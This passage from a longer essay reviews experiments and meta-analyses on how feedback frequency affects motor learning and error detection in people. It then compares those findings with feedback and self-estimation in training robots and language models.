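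Williams (1992), in *Generalizability of the Guidance Hypothesis to a Brief Acquisition Phase*, summarises Schmidt's theory of how people learn to detect errors. After each attempt, a person briefly remembers the starting conditions, the intended movement, the sensations it produced and the outcome. With practice they learn which sensations go with which outcomes, and can then judge a movement by how it felt. Feedback about the outcome, called knowledge of results, serves a similar purpose to the logged interventions that provide labels for a failure detector. People therefore need some feedback to learn what an error feels like, but according to the guidance hypothesis, too much stops them from paying attention to the feeling.

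Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, note that the 1984 review found only a few experiments that had tested people later without feedback. Two of them compared feedback on every attempt with feedback on as few as a tenth of attempts. Every group received feedback ten times, so the group with constant feedback made ten attempts and the group with the least frequent feedback made 100. The extra practice could explain why the group that made 100 attempts did better on the later test.

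Schmidt and Shapiro removed this problem by giving two groups of 16 students 102 attempts each. One group received feedback after every attempt and the other after every third. They found no significant difference between the groups ten minutes or two days later.

A second experiment, with 72 students, gave a clearer result. The students had to complete a movement in exactly one second, and they saw their times after every attempt or in batches of 5, 10 or 15. During practice, the average bias was 22 milliseconds with feedback after every attempt and 52 milliseconds with batches of 15. Two days later, without feedback, the order was reversed, at about 51 milliseconds for the first group and 26 for the second. One sentence of the report swaps these last two figures, but the rest makes the direction clear. All the students received the same information about each attempt, only at different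 times. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that students who had to wait may have practised estimating their own errors.

### Preventing errors and reporting them

Learners receive knowledge of results after they make an error, whereas an operator who takes over from a robot arm prevents the error. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared similar kinds of help by giving people either physical guidance or knowledge of results as they practised moving to a target. Half of each group received frequent help throughout, and the other half received it less often as practice went on.

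The learners who received frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test, which measured the practised skill. On the transfer test, which measured how well learners adapted to a new situation, both groups with frequent help were less accurate than the groups whose help had faded. The benefit of fading resembles Carr and colleagues' result with gradual removal of a shield. However, the experiment measured the accuracy of movements, not whether learners noticed their errors.

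In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, people traced a curve with a device whose forces either reduced or enlarged their errors. Practising with enlarged errors helped them learn the task. The group with reduced errors was outside the permitted distance from the curve for 45% of each attempt early in practice and 43% at the end, so it hardly improved even with the device's help.

*Failure to improve task performance after visuomotor training with error reduction feedback* (2023) describes the closest human counterpart to a silent repair. Young adults had to vary the force they applied in a set rhythm while a screen showed their errors. A group whose errors were made to look smaller didn't improve significantly, while a group that saw the full errors did. The researchers suggest that the reduced errors gave people a false impression of success. This group's performance also tended to decline during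 practice, so the failure probably wasn't due to losing help they had come to depend on.

### Asking people to estimate their own errors

Bruechert, Lai and Shea reported in 2003 that less frequent feedback improves error detection. In their experiment, 28 people squeezed a force gauge, aiming for 30%, 50% and 70% of their maximum grip strength. One group was told its results after every attempt and the other after half of them. In a later test, the group with less feedback was better both at the task and at estimating its own results. This directly supports the part of the guidance hypothesis most relevant here, although the difference in estimates only just reached statistical significance.

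In a follow-up with 30 people and a different task, both groups regularly had to estimate their results during practice. The groups then performed equally well, which could mean that constant feedback does no harm if people first have to judge their own attempt. But a study this small could easily miss a real difference, and it had no comparison group that practiced without estimating.

Feedback about someone else's errors may have a similar effect. In *Error detection processes during observational learning*, people watched another person perform a timing task. One group learned that person's results after every attempt, and the other after every second attempt. The second group became better at detecting errors in both the other person's performance and their own.

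Schmidt and Shapiro also tried to strengthen error detection directly, by having students guess their time before they learned it. In the first experiment, students who had guessed during practice were more accurate two days later, but only the men benefited. In the second, guessing had no overall benefit, and it seemed to help men and harm women. Schmidt and Shapiro describe these failures to replicate as puzzling and discouraging.

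In two further experiments, the researchers tried to prevent guessing by letting one group read its time from a clock the instant the movement ended. The other groups waited eight or nine seconds for their times, and one of them had to guess its time while waiting. The table shows how much each group's times varied two days later, when nobody received feedback.

| Feedback during practice | Third experiment (78 students) | Fourth experiment (60 students) |
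|---|---|---|
| At once | 167 ms | 58 ms |
| After a delay | 142 ms | 35 ms |
| After a delay, with a guess first | 103 ms | 35 ms |

Instant feedback led to the worst performance both times, but the differences were significant only in the third experiment. In a questionnaire after another experiment, most of the students who hadn't been told to guess admitted guessing anyway, which may explain why telling people to guess had such inconsistent effects. Instant feedback may do harm because it arrives before people have had time to judge their attempts for themselves.

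Longer delays don't seem to add anything in ordinary teaching. *ManyClasses 1* compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback a few days later in 38 classes. The estimated effect on later assessments was 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05. But students normally finish an answer before getting feedback on it, so even immediate feedback probably left them time to judge their work.

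In *Examining the impact of error estimation on the effects of self-controlled feedback* (Barros et al., 2019), people who had to estimate their errors learned best in one experiment. The second experiment showed a similar but non-significant pattern, and in it people who estimated their errors more accurately also learned the task better. That correlation fits the theory, but it could also arise because skilled people are better at both.

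### What remains when the experiments are pooled

Individual experiments on feedback frequency have had conflicting results. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024), people learning a balance task improved with feedback on 67% of attempts but not with feedback on every attempt. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people used sound feedback to learn to coordinate the joints of one arm. After the sound stopped, those who had heard it on every attempt did better than those who had heard it on half.

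*Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) combined the results of 40 studies. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring less frequent feedback. The average effect on accuracy was −0.21 during practice, 0.15 a few minutes later (not significant) and 0.22 after at least a day. The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal, but it is small. With a difference of 0.22, a randomly chosen person from the group with less feedback would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time.

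Even this may be an overestimate. Marschall and colleagues had to leave out 44 studies because too many of their statistics were missing, and these studies were much less likely to support the hypothesis.

| Time of measurement | Included studies that support the hypothesis | Excluded studies that support it |
|---|---|---|
| During practice | 14 of 25 | 4 of 43 |
| A few minutes later | 11 of 22 | 2 of 28 |
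| A day or more later | 15 of 25 | 4 of 23 |

Researchers seem to have reported their statistics more fully when the results came out as predicted. If the 23 excluded studies in the last row had an average effect of zero and counted equally, the long-term effect would fall from 0.22 to about 0.1. Marschall and colleagues also calculate that adding two or three studies with no effect would bring the averages below 0.2, their limit for a weak effect. This adds little, because the averages of 0.21 and 0.22 are barely above that limit.

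The effect was larger for laboratory tasks after a day or more (0.38) and in studies with more than 90 practice attempts (0.55), but there was no consistent pattern for sports. Golfers can see where the ball goes, so they may have less reason to depend on outside help. These subgroups contain few studies, and the reversal was clearer in the studies that Marschall and colleagues rated as poor than in those they rated as good.

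These studies also suggest a simpler explanation. When feedback stops, the situation is unfamiliar to people who always practised with it, but not to people who sometimes practised without it. The first group's performance could therefore drop temporarily because conditions changed, even if both groups can detect errors equally well.

Two later analyses found even less support. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which was preregistered (its methods were fixed in advance), found 74 eligible articles, but effects could be calculated for only 37 studies, with 1,145 people. Less frequent feedback had an effect of 0.06 soon after practice and 0.21 about a day later, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*,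 included 61 papers and 2,228 people. They found no significant effect of less frequent feedback at any point and judged the studies to be severely underpowered, meaning far too small to detect the effects they tested for.

The studies in the preregistered analysis average about 31 people each. If the true effect is 0.21, a study of that size with two equal groups will find a significant difference less than one time in ten. Finding it four times in five would take about 360 people per group. The long-term effect could therefore be small or zero.

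These analyses pooled measures of how well people performed, not how well they detected errors. They weaken the claim that constant feedback harms learning, but they don't directly test whether it harms error detection. The evidence that it does comes from a few small experiments.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The guidance hypothesis depends on people having a source of information besides outside feedback. A person who isn't told their score can still feel the movement and learn something from it. Outside feedback may draw their attention away from those sensations. Schmidt and Shapiro's students could also have learned by guessing the results of attempts that got no feedback.

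A language model trained with verifiable rewards has no other feedback when a mark is missing. An unmarked answer has no reward and doesn't change the model, so withholding half the marks would only halve the number of labels. A robot has cameras and joint sensors, but it learns from them only if its designers give it a training objective that uses their data, as Liu and colleagues did when they trained a model to predict future states. Even in people, the effect of less frequent feedback may depend on the task. Schorer, Cañal-Bruland and Cobley (2010), in *Frequency of knowledge of results does not influence perceptual learning and retention*, found that the frequency of feedback made no difference when novices learned a perceptual task.

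People's dependence on feedback has a closer parallel in AI systems that receive the overseer's signal as an input. A person can use a score both to judge one attempt and to adjust the next, and a language model can use a teacher's comments in the same way when it revises its answer. A model trained only to use such comments may do worse without them. Developers can avoid this by hiding the comments from the model and training it to predict them, as Klissarov and colleagues did. People can't separate the two uses as cleanly, because they can act on a score as soon as they learn it.

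People and AI models also differ in how they forget. In the experiment with batches of feedback, the groups differed after two days but not after ten minutes. Schmidt and Shapiro therefore suggest that waiting for feedback may have made people forget less without teaching them more. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't forget from one day to the next, so it would not get that benefit.

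The experiments on guessing are more relevant to AI. A person who guesses their time before seeing it makes a judgement that the feedback can correct. RLCR similarly has a language model state its confidence, then scores that confidence against the checker's mark. Its effect on calibration was much clearer than the effect of guessing on students' accuracy. One reason may be that many students guess without being told to, whereas a model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards isn't rewarded for predicting its mark.
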